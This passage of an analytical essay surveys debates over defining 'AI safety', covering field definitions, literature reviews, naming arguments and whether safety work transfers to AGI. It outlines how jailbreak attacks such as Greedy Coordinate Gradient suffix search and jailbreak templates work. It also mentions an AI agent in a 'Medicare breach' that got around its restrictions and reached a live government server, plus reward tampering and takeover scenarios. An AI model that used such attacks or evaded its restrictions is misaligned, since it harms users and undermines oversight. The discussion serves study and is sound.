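The other rival is the Engineering Conception, which defines AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Work belongs to the field only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude both Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them.

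### What a good definition should do

Conceptual engineering is the attempt to assess and improve the concepts we use. Astronomers did this in 2006, when they redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. They had been finding other bodies much like Pluto and wanted a category that sorted them sensibly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take the same approach to "AI safety". They want a definition that explains why typical AI safety projects belong to one field, and that helps reduce harm from AI once people adopt it.

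They point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Research on interpreting a model's internal computations has no special connection with catastrophe, so the Catastrophic Conception would admit such work only with the extra assumption that its lessons will carry over to future systems. Harms of very different sizes can also have a common cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from.

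Suppose two teams run nearly the same experiment, but only one adds that the results will help with more capable systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, only that team is doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. Their own definition has a milder form of the same problem, because it also depends on aims. Training a chatbot on human ratings can make it both less harmful and more pleasant to use, but under their definition this work would be AI safety if the team did it to prevent harm and not if it did it to sell subscriptions.

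A shared aim is also a fairly weak reason to treat two groups as one field. Trauma surgeons and crash barrier designers both reduce harm from cars, but they attend different conferences and probably lose little by it. Whether the same is true of researchers on bias and researchers on superintelligence depends on how much they can learn from each other, which we can't determine by defining the field.

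### Three imagined communities

Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to show that the Safety Conception would reduce harm. The first is broad. It ranks projects solely by how much harm it expects them to prevent, and governments consult its experts on the same basis. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third considers all harms but only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the broad community would prevent the most harm, because the other two automatically disadvantage some useful projects and experts.

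For example, suppose there is enough money for two of four projects. Two of the projects concern future catastrophes and would reduce expected harm by 10 and 8 units. The other two concern present harms and would reduce it by 9 and 3 units. The broad community funds the 10 and the 9, for a total of 19. The catastrophe-only community funds the 10 and the 8, for a total of 18. Whatever the numbers, the broad community never does worse, because it can always pick the projects that the catastrophe-only community picked.

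The broad community therefore wins largely because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by expected harm reduction, and then compare the communities on that same measure. A real community that adopts a broad definition may not rank projects this way. If its reviewers favour projects whose results are easy to check, and those happen to be the two on present harms, they will fund the projects with expected harm reductions of 9 and 3. The total of 12 is well below what the restricted community achieves.

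Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on existing systems. They count this in favour of a broad field, since research that others can check is worth having. But it also suggests that reviewers in a broad field would come to favour work on present systems even where it would prevent less harm.

Some of their argument holds even without perfect ranking. A community that ignores people who study misinformation may miss ideas that would help with deceptive AI. The Edinburgh Futures Institute likewise argues that interdisciplinary teams in "responsible AI" developed most of the best safety tools, including forms of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition could help companies talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. These claims are about how people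 behave, so evidence could support or undermine them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field would not have to neglect catastrophes, because work on them would lose only its automatic priority. The community would still put that work first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't, in which case a community that always puts it first is making people less safe.

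This reply is sound for the imagined community, but real reviewers disagree about merit for the same reasons they disagree about superintelligence. Consider a project that would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction. A reviewer who puts that risk at 1% will expect the project to save about eight million of the eight billion people alive. A reviewer who puts it at one in a billion will expect it to save less than one. Calling the whole field "AI safety" only moves their disagreement from a dispute about definitions to a grant panel.

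### Broad remits in practice

Organisations with broad remits show little sign of ranking all their subjects on one scale. According to Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the American AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. A list of subjects doesn't specify how staff should divide their time among them. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy to divide the labour with other bodies, not to rank subjects by merit.

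Ranking projects on merit would also be a huge task. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and found that writers often used one word for different problems or different words for the same problem. A funder comparing even one project per risk would need 1,725 estimates of harm prevented, many of them about events that have never happened.

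Albergotti argues that no single organisation could attend to every effect of AI. He compares a broad AI safety remit to asking the American agency that protects workers from physical injury to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. This is a good reason to have specialised organisations, but a broad field can contain them, as medicine contains cancer institutes. His argument does count against Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendation that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Google had recently moved 90% of one AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, though the move alone doesn't show whether its products became safer.

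### What the Safety Conception leaves out

The Safety Conception is broad, but it excludes a good deal of research on AI and values. For example, a researcher might design a way for people who are refused a loan by a bank's software to find out why and challenge the decision. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that such work needn't aim to reduce future harm, because people may value an explanation for its own sake. They also place most work on accountability outside the field, because the main goal of that work is justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

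Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others mostly fall outside the field too, as does work on using AI to help people flourish, for instance through new forms of political representation. The boundary isn't sharp, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the private concentration of power among the subjects that AI safety should cover. The field would therefore include studies of the harm such concentration does, but perhaps not studies of whether it is legitimate. A funder who adopted their definition would still need a separate budget for some of what people call AI ethics.

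### The political case for breadth

Two years earlier, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued for a wider approach in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). The British government was then putting £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wrote that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

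In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes a sociotechnical approach as one that studies an AI system as part of the larger social systems around it. In the Medicare breach, a purely technical study would examine why the agent got around the restrictions. A sociotechnical study would also examine why an internal evaluation could reach a live government server, and why OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government. These questions would matter just as much with a far more dangerous agent. Lazar and Nelson's argument is therefore partly about methods, and someone who cared only about extinction could accept that part.

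They also argued that AI safety should cover a wider range of harms. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they wrote that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values. The American government took a similar position that November, when Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities (quoted in Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*).

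Nelson later told Albergotti that foundational work on AI safety had always used a broad definition, and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Albergotti gives nearly the opposite account, in which a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term for most of the previous decade, while researchers studying bias had thought of themselves as working in a different field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives some support to each account, since it covered ordinary robots but set fairness and privacy aside.

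### What researchers publish on AI safety

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that tying AI safety closely to existential risk has three drawbacks. It may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it from other directions. It could lead the public to think the field deals only with extinction. And people who doubt the predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general.

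They then reviewed the research literature, starting with a search of two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with at least one word about building or running a system, such as "model" or "data". The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following references outwards from 11 influential works, a method called snowball sampling. After reading titles and abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 papers, about one in seven.

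They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. From most to least frequent, with an example of each, these were:

1. noise and outliers, as when wrong labels in the training data spoil a classifier;
2. lack of monitoring, as when nobody can tell how a system reached its decision;
3. system misspecification, as when designers misunderstand what users need;
4. lack of control enforcement, as when an agent's goals differ from human preferences;
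5. unsafe exploration, as when a robot tries something dangerous while learning;
6. adversarial attacks, as when someone alters an input to fool the system;
7. non-stationary distributions, as when conditions change after training;
8. undesirable behaviour, as when an agent tampers with its own reward.

The few papers directly about existential risk fall under "undesirable behaviour". Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, says that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. The eighth-place ranking of "undesirable behaviour" understates interest in problems AGI researchers care about, because misaligned goals are counted under "lack of control enforcement".

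The breadth that the review found comes partly from its search terms. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if it tolerates errors in the data, so a search for that word will bring in many papers on noise and outliers, the most common type. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reduced this problem by dropping papers that didn't state a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation. They also dropped papers that applied only to one very specific use, which may have removed some work on narrow systems such as cars.

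The review's choice of sources had a larger effect. It covered mainly peer-reviewed papers and, as it acknowledges, left out the online forums where much of the discussion of superintelligence takes place. Its search also ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it misses nearly all the research on recent chatbots and agents.

The review shows that plenty of peer-reviewed work fits a broad definition of AI safety. It can't show that the people who did that work think of themselves as AI safety researchers. It also doesn't test the three drawbacks, which concern how researchers, the public and sceptics react to the existential framing. We would need surveys or experiments for that.

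### Two groups of researchers

If AI safety and AI ethics belong to one field, we might expect their researchers to work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they do. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

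About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5% matched both. Roytburg and Miller gave each author a score based on the same keywords and drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group.

That figure probably exaggerates the separation, because the authors' labels come from the same papers that link them. Two people who wrote all their papers together will always get the same label, whatever their interests. Roytburg and Miller found that the real network was significantly more divided than networks with randomly shuffled labels. But shuffling also separates the labels from the shared papers they were based on, so the comparison doesn't correct for this effect. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed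 record.

They also traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, to see who connects the groups. The 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the groups depends on a small elite. But with shuffled labels, the share was still 52.9%. So most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would make them important links between almost any two groups.

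Distances in the network also show a division, though a less stark one than the 83.1% suggests. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be linked this way to each other than to safety researchers.

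Ethics and safety papers seldom discuss each other's field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two sets of concerns. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

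Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't measure intent. Researchers writing about noisy data may simply have no reason to discuss ethics. Their finding that AI safety and AI ethics research share problems is more useful to advocates of a broad field. For instance, when conditions change after training, safety researchers ask whether a system still performs well, and ethics researchers ask whether it still treats people fairly.

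### Would a shared name bring them together?

A vague name can help people cooperate. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a boundary object, something that different communities can use together without agreeing on exactly what it is. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety issue, whereas a 2024 California bill focused on mass casualties and major financial damage. A system could meet either standard and fail the other. Yet President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered both civil rights and biosecurity under the heading of safe AI.

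People can also share a name and still work separately. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI includes both safety and ethics in its name, but Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tends to sort them into separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each group states its priorities at the same event but nobody works through the disagreements. They put 72 papers in that category and 59 in the category for serious attempts to connect the two fields' problems.

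None of these studies compares collaboration before and after a change of name, so they don't show what a shared name would do by itself. Roytburg and Miller attribute the limited collaboration to separate conferences, departments and funding streams. If they are right, a shared name would change little while those stayed in place. They recommend conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to co-author papers, with reviewers from both groups. A funder could attach similar conditions to its grants without first persuading everyone to call the work AI safety.

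Complete integration might not be desirable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more work on shared problems, but they accept that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced merger would dilute.

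## What are the arguments for giving AGI safety its own name?

Andrew Critch wants researchers on bias and researchers on superintelligence to work together, but he also wants different names for their work. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he recalled hearing many times that self-driving car navigation is "not really AI safety". He asked what AI safety could be if it didn't include keeping AI-driven cars from crashing. The people he had heard were thinking of human extinction but hadn't said so.

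### Finding the right course

The reader who disagreed with Sharkey in 2017 asked what to expect from a class or a journal on AI safety: "Robot mishaps or the alignment problem?" This argument for separate names depends on two reasonable assumptions, that people choose courses and papers by their labels and that the two subjects differ enough for a wrong choice to waste their time. A student who wants to write collision-avoidance software would gain little from a course on how a superintelligence might resist correction. An editor who sent a paper on superintelligence to a robotics engineer might get a poor review.

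Sharkey's reply, that people could tell hardware accidents from AI accidents, doesn't help a student choosing between two courses that are both about software.

A name narrow enough to exclude robot collisions may also exclude behaviour the field needs to cover. The reader suggested "Artificial Intelligence Motivation", because most software doesn't seem to have motives and so would be hard to include. Sharkey worried that the word would make people think of machines as human. The reader pointed out that animals have motives too, but then noticed that "motivation" didn't seem to cover phototaxis, the movement of a simple organism towards or away from light, which seemed like the simplest behaviour worth worrying about.

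The best reply to the findability argument is that parts of a field can have their own names, as the branches of medicine do. The argument therefore supports giving AGI safety a name, but it doesn't require taking it out of AI safety.

### Winning agreement under a broad name

Another commenter on Sharkey's post objected that the "accidents" framing invites a motte-and-bailey argument, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named after a type of medieval castle. In such an argument, a speaker makes a bold claim (the bailey), retreats to a safe one that sounds similar (the motte) when challenged, and later carries on as if they had defended the bold claim.

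According to the commenter, the motte is "preventing accidents" and the bailey is the view of superintelligence held by Bostrom and MIRI. For example, a speaker might ask a ministry to support preventing AI accidents, and the officials, thinking of car crashes, might agree. The speaker could then announce that the ministry supports research on superintelligence, and ask any official who objects whether they favour accidents.

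This is a good objection to the speaker, but a broad name only makes the trick easier, and a narrow name wouldn't prevent it. Someone could still win support for "AGI safety" by talking about chatbot errors. Sharkey wanted each side to say how large an accident it thought possible, which would bring the disagreement into the open.

Critch suggests reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous. He says it reads perfectly well that way, and he means this as praise, since people can agree with the paper whether or not they worry about extinction. The paper defends the claims it makes, so it isn't a motte-and-bailey argument, but it would become part of one if somebody cited its popularity as evidence that experts fear extinction.

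Critch also says that people who feared extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism. He isn't sure this was a mistake, because before 2018 it was hard to get computer scientists to discuss bad outcomes at all. By 2020 he thought the euphemism had become a problem.

A broad name can also attract political opposition. An attendee at an industry meeting on the subject told Albergotti that the wider definition mixed political issues such as content moderation with non-political ones such as bioweapons. The attendee feared that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI". In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger writes that this has since happened, and that the Trump administration and technology interests have used the association to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction. He isn't sure how well the tactic has worked. A separate name might not have helped, because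 opponents of regulation had other reasons to dismiss these worries.

### Different tests of success

If product safety and AGI safety are both called "safety", people may take success at one as evidence about the other. Product safety tests check whether a product will harm the people who use it, while AGI safety researchers study whether humans will keep control of systems far more capable than they are. A company could sell only models that pass its product safety tests and spend the revenue on building one that humans can't control. Critch and Krueger warn that techniques which work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a "false sense of security".

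The level of risk that counts as safe can even differ between AGI and narrow AI. Yudkowsky has said he would accept an AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, if it could do enough to end the danger from other AGIs, but no car maker could call a product safe by that standard.

A defender of the broad name can reply that engineers already certify each system for a stated use, so a certificate for one model does not cover its successor. This reply works well when people state the use, but less well when a company says only that it is committed to safety.

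Some harms don't appear in tests of a single system. Critch's example is pollution. Suppose a car journey is worth 10 units to the driver and does 15 units of harm, spread evenly over a town of 1,000 people. The driver bears only 0.015 units of the harm, so he or she has good reason to go. But if all 1,000 people make such a journey, each gains 10 units and loses 15. AI systems could similarly do exactly what their own users want and leave everyone worse off. Critch thinks existential catastrophe is most likely to come from side effects of this kind.

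### The case for "existential safety"

Critch and Krueger don't assume that a dangerous system must be an AGI, so they describe the danger by its effects. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change. A system might become prepotent by doing science better than all human scientists together, by copying itself faster than people could respond, or by persuading nations to hand over their resources. They point out that a virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than it, because the virus only has to defeat the animal's immune system.

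"AGI safety" would be the wrong name for what they want to study, because it would leave out a system that replicates quickly but can do little else.

They focus on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. In the interview, Critch reserves "existential" for literal extinction and prefers "societal-scale risk" for other disasters, such as a permanent totalitarian regime. He doesn't want people to split over whether a particular disaster would be worse than extinction. His written definition that November also covered risks of comparable moral significance.

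Critch and Krueger treat existential safety as only partly an extension of present-day safety work. Some safety solutions for cars may carry over to more powerful systems, but Critch and Krueger think AI ethics could also become a matter of survival, because fairness and accountability affect how people govern powerful technology. Critch says that "safety" usually refers to acute risks, which occur at a particular time and place, and that ethics is about getting many parties to avoid harming one another. Existential safety needs both, so a separate name could bring some ethics researchers closer to the study of extinction, if they were willing to use it.

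### Should the field have to defend its priority?

Some people think that AGI safety will determine whether humanity survives. If they are right, the field shouldn't have to compete with work on hiring software for grants and places at conferences. This argument assumes that the danger is large enough to come first and that reviewers in a broad field would fail to see this.

The first premise is what people disagree about. If AGI safety had its own name, its members wouldn't have to argue the point with one another, but they would still have to persuade outsiders, as they would in the broad field that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. The second premise is more plausible, because reviewers who think the idea of extinction is absurd will probably mark down work on preventing it.

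Critch and Krueger say explicitly that they aren't presenting existential safety as an overriding ethical priority. Critch tells people who fear extinction not to get angry with those who study unfair lending, because both groups are trying to get computer scientists to admit that their research can do harm.

Critch has another reason for distinguishing kinds of safety work that doesn't require ranking harms. Companies such as Uber and Google already have strong incentives to make their products cope with changing conditions, but nobody has a similar incentive to make systems from different companies and countries work together without disaster. Critch compares this to a patient who gets a large medical bill because the doctor, the receptionist and the insurer each assumed that someone else had checked whether the treatment was covered. A separate name could draw attention to this work, but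 "AGI safety" would describe it badly, because the problem arises from how systems interact.

### "AGI safety", "AI safety" or "alignment"?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AGI, prefers the name "AGI safety". In *Branding*, he gives three reasons for choosing it over "AI alignment":

- Engineers, politicians and military leaders understand and approve of "safety", whereas "alignment" means nothing to them at first.
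- "AGI safety" includes work that isn't exactly alignment, such as confining a system, limiting it to one task or forecasting when AGI will arrive.
- "Value alignment" is vague. If love is a human value, an aligned AGI should help people fall in love, but it shouldn't fall in love itself.

One commenter had heard from a friend that military leaders in Washington distinctly dislike the word "safety". Someone replied that DARPA, the American military research agency, had programmes with names such as Safe Genes and Safe Documents. Neither point is much evidence of how officials in general react to the word.

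All three names can be misused. A developer can achieve "AI safety" by building something harmless and useless. People can narrow "alignment" to making a weak chatbot follow instructions, or to teaching a machine human values, which leaves out other ways of making it safe. "AGI safety" is somewhat harder to misuse because "general" implies a certain level of ability, but a company could still call a weak system an AGI and then declare it safe. The name also excludes a collection of narrow services that together transform the world. That omission would matter little to Byrnes if such a collection is unlikely to come before AGI, but it would be serious for Critch and Krueger.

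### Concept creep

People who want to protect the engineering meaning of "safety" have their own reasons for separate names. Fearnley and Habli take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who described in 2016 how words for harm spread to new kinds of thing (horizontal creep) and to milder ones (vertical creep). "Bullying", for example, once meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to single or unintentional acts.

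Fearnley and Habli call the extension of "safety" to systemic injustice and existential risk horizontal creep. The word has also spread vertically, from injury and trauma to low mood and emotional dependence. They cite proposals to test language models for their effects on users' emotional wellbeing, and attribute the change largely to the technology, since older industrial systems couldn't hold long personal conversations with lonely people.

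They see two benefits in the wider meaning of "safety". Considering many harms together can reveal how they interact and where reducing one increases another. Safety cases may also become clearer, because developers have to say which harms they mean and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This partly makes up for a problem the wider meaning created, which is that engineers now have to specify the harm, something they had less need to do when everyone assumed it was physical.

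One argument for a separate name is that "AI safety" has come to cover too much. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A field with that many aims may become too vague to guide anyone. Fearnley and Habli also blame the broader meaning for splitting researchers into factions, as some resent the inclusion of injustice and others don't want to be associated with the movements behind work on extinction. A broad meaning can also encourage "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety.

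Fearnley and Habli support their claims about these disadvantages mainly with examples and quotations, and they don't measure whether the benefits are larger. The factions may also have causes other than a shared name, since groups with different names can be hostile to each other too. Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms were roughly synonymous until he joined OpenAI in 2022 and learned that the two communities "despise each other".

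### Refusing the shared label

Some safety engineers think much of what is called AI safety isn't about safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that alignment shouldn't count as part of safety at all. Alignment means making a system do what people want, which is a matter of meeting requirements, while safety engineers ask what harm a system could cause even when it meets them. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if this forced another road user to speed up, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could get into the correct lane but cause a crash by breaking the safety requirement.

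Khlaaf is right that alignment doesn't guarantee safety, but alignment research is still safety research. A powerful system that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard, and work to prevent a hazard belongs to safety engineering even if other hazards remain. Her argument applies better to companies that assume a model is safe because it follows instructions.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, also argues that safety depends on how a system's parts, operators and managers interact, because many accidents happen when every part works as intended. Treating safety as a matter of better performance shifts responsibility to front-line developers or to customers. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies this approach to the *International AI Safety Report*, welcoming its mention of system safety but criticising the dominant understanding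 of AI safety as too technical.

Some AI ethics researchers deny that they ever belonged to the same field as AI safety researchers. When journalists asked the linguist Emily Bender in 2023 about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, she replied, in a post excerpted by OODA Loop, that the two had never been a whole that could split. She contrasted "fantasies" of all-powerful machines with research on harms that people are already suffering, and thought that the story of a split obscured that research. Bender's history is largely correct, since concern about superintelligence grew up separately from research on bias, but separate origins don't rule out a common name now. Her stronger argument is that one of the two subjects is imaginary, and anyone who agrees will think a shared label gives it credibility.

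*The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rejects "AI safety" for another reason and prefers "responsible AI". It accepts that people use AI harmfully, for instance to make fake pornography of real people, but argues that only applications can be safe or unsafe, not the technology itself. This argument fits deepfakes well but the Medicare breach less well, because OpenAI's intended application was harmless and the agent's own behaviour caused the trouble.

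### Which core to keep?

People who want a narrower term disagree about what it should cover. The people Critch overheard would include extinction but not car crashes. Fearnley and Habli's engineering baseline includes car crashes but leaves out extinction and unfair hiring. Khlaaf is strict about methods but counts a broad range of harms. One of her examples of a hazard is a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others. Bender would keep the focus on present harms, whether or not that work is called "safety".

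They also disagree about what has gone wrong. Fearnley and Habli describe a concept that has grown, whereas the podcast episode *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf* (Computer Says Kill, 2026) presents Khlaaf's view that the AI industry is shrinking an established field. Both could be true if companies have lengthened the list of harms and weakened the standards of proof. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) addresses those standards by contrasting AI with nuclear power. It notes that early risk analyses helped establish how much nuclear risk society would accept, but governments have yet to agree on a comparable limit for AI.

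Engineers also disagree. Habli and McDermid (2024) ask in *AI safety navigating the expanding landscape of potential harms* whether their profession can realistically take on AI's less tangible harms. Habli then proposed a comprehensive definition in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, which lists psychological and social harm among the consequences of AI failures. A funder who restricted "AI safety" to its proper meaning would have to choose between these experts.

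### A broad name with named parts

The alternative is to keep "AI safety" for the whole field and give its parts names that people use. This would answer the findability argument if course and journal titles included those names. It would also largely answer the motte-and-bailey objection, because a speaker who asks for money for "existential safety" has already made the contested claim. It wouldn't satisfy people who think AGI safety should never have to defend its priority, unless the parts also had separate budgets.

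The names would have to state what separates the parts of AI safety. Since "AGI safety" and "existential safety" overlap, a list that treats them as mutually exclusive will misclassify some work. General-purpose systems need their own part. Each part also needs its own test of success, so that a company can't offer a low rate of offensive answers as evidence that it could control a superintelligence. At a minimum, researchers and policymakers would have to be explicit about what they mean by safety, as Fearnley and Habli ask.

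The main difficulty is that people shorten names. "Existential safety" has been available since 2020, yet Krueger reports that people in 2026 are again using "AI safety" as shorthand for it. Good intentions are unlikely to change this habit, but editors, universities and funders can set rules. A journal could require every abstract to name the system studied and the harm the work is meant to prevent.

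## Does safety work on narrow and present-day systems help with AGI?

Much of the dispute over the name depends on transfer, the extent to which safety work on one kind of system helps make another kind safe. Suppose a funder pays for Ermon's methods for reliable probability estimates because of self-driving cars. If the methods also help engineers correct a superintelligence's goals, the grant has supported AGI safety too and the name of the programme hardly matters, but if they are useful only in cars, the grant has done nothing for AGI safety. The reader who told Sharkey that AI safety "may not help much with AGI Safety" was guessing that transfer is low.

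We can't directly measure whether safety work transfers to AGI, because there is no agreed example of AGI to test. We can look instead at what happened to safety methods when researchers moved from narrow systems to language models, and at experiments on how far safety training generalizes within a language model. People and institutions can also remain useful when methods don't transfer. Researchers whose technique stops working may go on to find a better one, and a rule requiring companies to report accidents may outlast both techniques.

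### From altered images to manipulated prompts

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when someone deliberately gives it misleading input. Researchers studied it in image classifiers for years before chatbots existed. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of system with closely related attacks.

The attack on image classifiers, projected gradient descent, starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. If a pixel's value has changed by more than a fixed limit, the attacker reduces the change to that limit. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a person would barely notice the changes.

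Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a related attack on language models, adds a string of text to the end of a harmful request. The attacker again calculates which changes would help, but words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so the calculation only produces a shortlist of substitutions. The attacker tries these on the model, keeps the best one and repeats until the model answers requests it would normally refuse.

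Researchers also had to rethink what counts as a successful attack. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The test set that Ren and colleagues used lists 410 behaviours that break laws or norms. The attacker is often the chatbot's user, who has no need to hide the manipulation. Ren and colleagues tested 1,405 templates that people had written to get around models' restrictions, and a method in which a second language model writes and refines the prompts. Image classifiers had no comparable weakness because they don't take written instructions.

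The mathematics and the habit of attacking one's own system carried over from image robustness to chatbots, but the attacks needed a good deal of new work. A 2015 grant for image robustness would probably have helped make chatbots safer, but chatbot work would still have needed its own grant.

### From image classifiers to language models

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained system produces its outputs. Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, did some of its best-known early work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers generally found the pictures that most strongly activated a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, and worked out what the pictures had in common. They then traced how neurons combined into circuits. One neuron was puzzling because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts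 of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network without enough neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Language models looked even more tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that a 2023 study of a small language model gave the median neuron an interpretability score of 0 out of 14, and that his own project at OpenAI that year could explain only about 1.7% of neurons. Many researchers kept the goal they had with image classifiers but changed their main tool. Instead of studying neurons directly, they trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first one's activity into cleaner parts.

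The new tool also had problems with transfer. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that strategies that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, and that different teams mapping the same model reported different results. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that by December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

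In October 2026 Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the original image evidence. The cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, which cat faces and car fronts share. InceptionV1's last layer was hard to interpret mainly because of flaws in the network's design. A better design, with the same size and training data, made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) had one main function.

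thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. That is still a large improvement, although the tools and the standard for success have changed too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output and found one adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

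If Cammarata is right, language-model researchers inherited a mistake along with a research programme. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the poor results on language models in 2023 gave people an independent reason to give up on neurons. But the episode shows that studying narrow systems can mislead researchers as well as teach them. Researchers who had studied only InceptionV1 couldn't tell whether its confusing last layer reflected something general about neural networks or a fault in one old design.

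Knowing what individual neurons represent may not be enough for AGI safety. According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete understanding of a model. For example, a neuron that represents pointed objects could also be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron that represents socks.

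### People and institutions

Paul Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2017 he and his colleagues demonstrated it on simulated robots and Atari games. The method was later key to making ChatGPT possible, as Rob Wiblin recounts in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Christiano later led safety at the US government's main AI agency.

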